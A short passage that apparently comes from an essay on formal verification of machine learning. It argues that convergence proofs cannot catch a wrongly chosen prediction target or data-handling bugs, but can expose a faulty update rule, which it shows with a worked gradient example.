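Dickson's objection applies to the loss. Suppose a hospital wants to find its sickest patients and trains a model to predict how much each patient's treatment will cost. Some very ill patients cost little because they cannot get treatment. A proof that training reaches the lowest possible loss would show that the model predicts costs as well as it can on the training data, but the model would still overlook these patients. Better optimisation would not help, because the error is in the choice of what to predict.

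Some programming errors don't affect whether a convergence theorem holds. For example, a program that pairs every image with the label of the next image can still compute the gradient of its loss correctly and minimise that loss, so the theorem holds for it too. To exclude this error, the specification has to cover how the program reads its data.

The design argument is stronger for the training loop, where people can choose a language with a formal definition and state exactly what each update should do. One algorithm in Lan's textbook sets the new parameters equal to a quantity that it should use only to compute the step. On the loss x²/2, starting from x = 1 with step size ½, the correct update moves to ½, but the printed update gives 1 again, so a program that follows it never moves. An attempt to prove that this program converges to the minimum would fail, and the failed step would lead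 the programmer to the faulty line.
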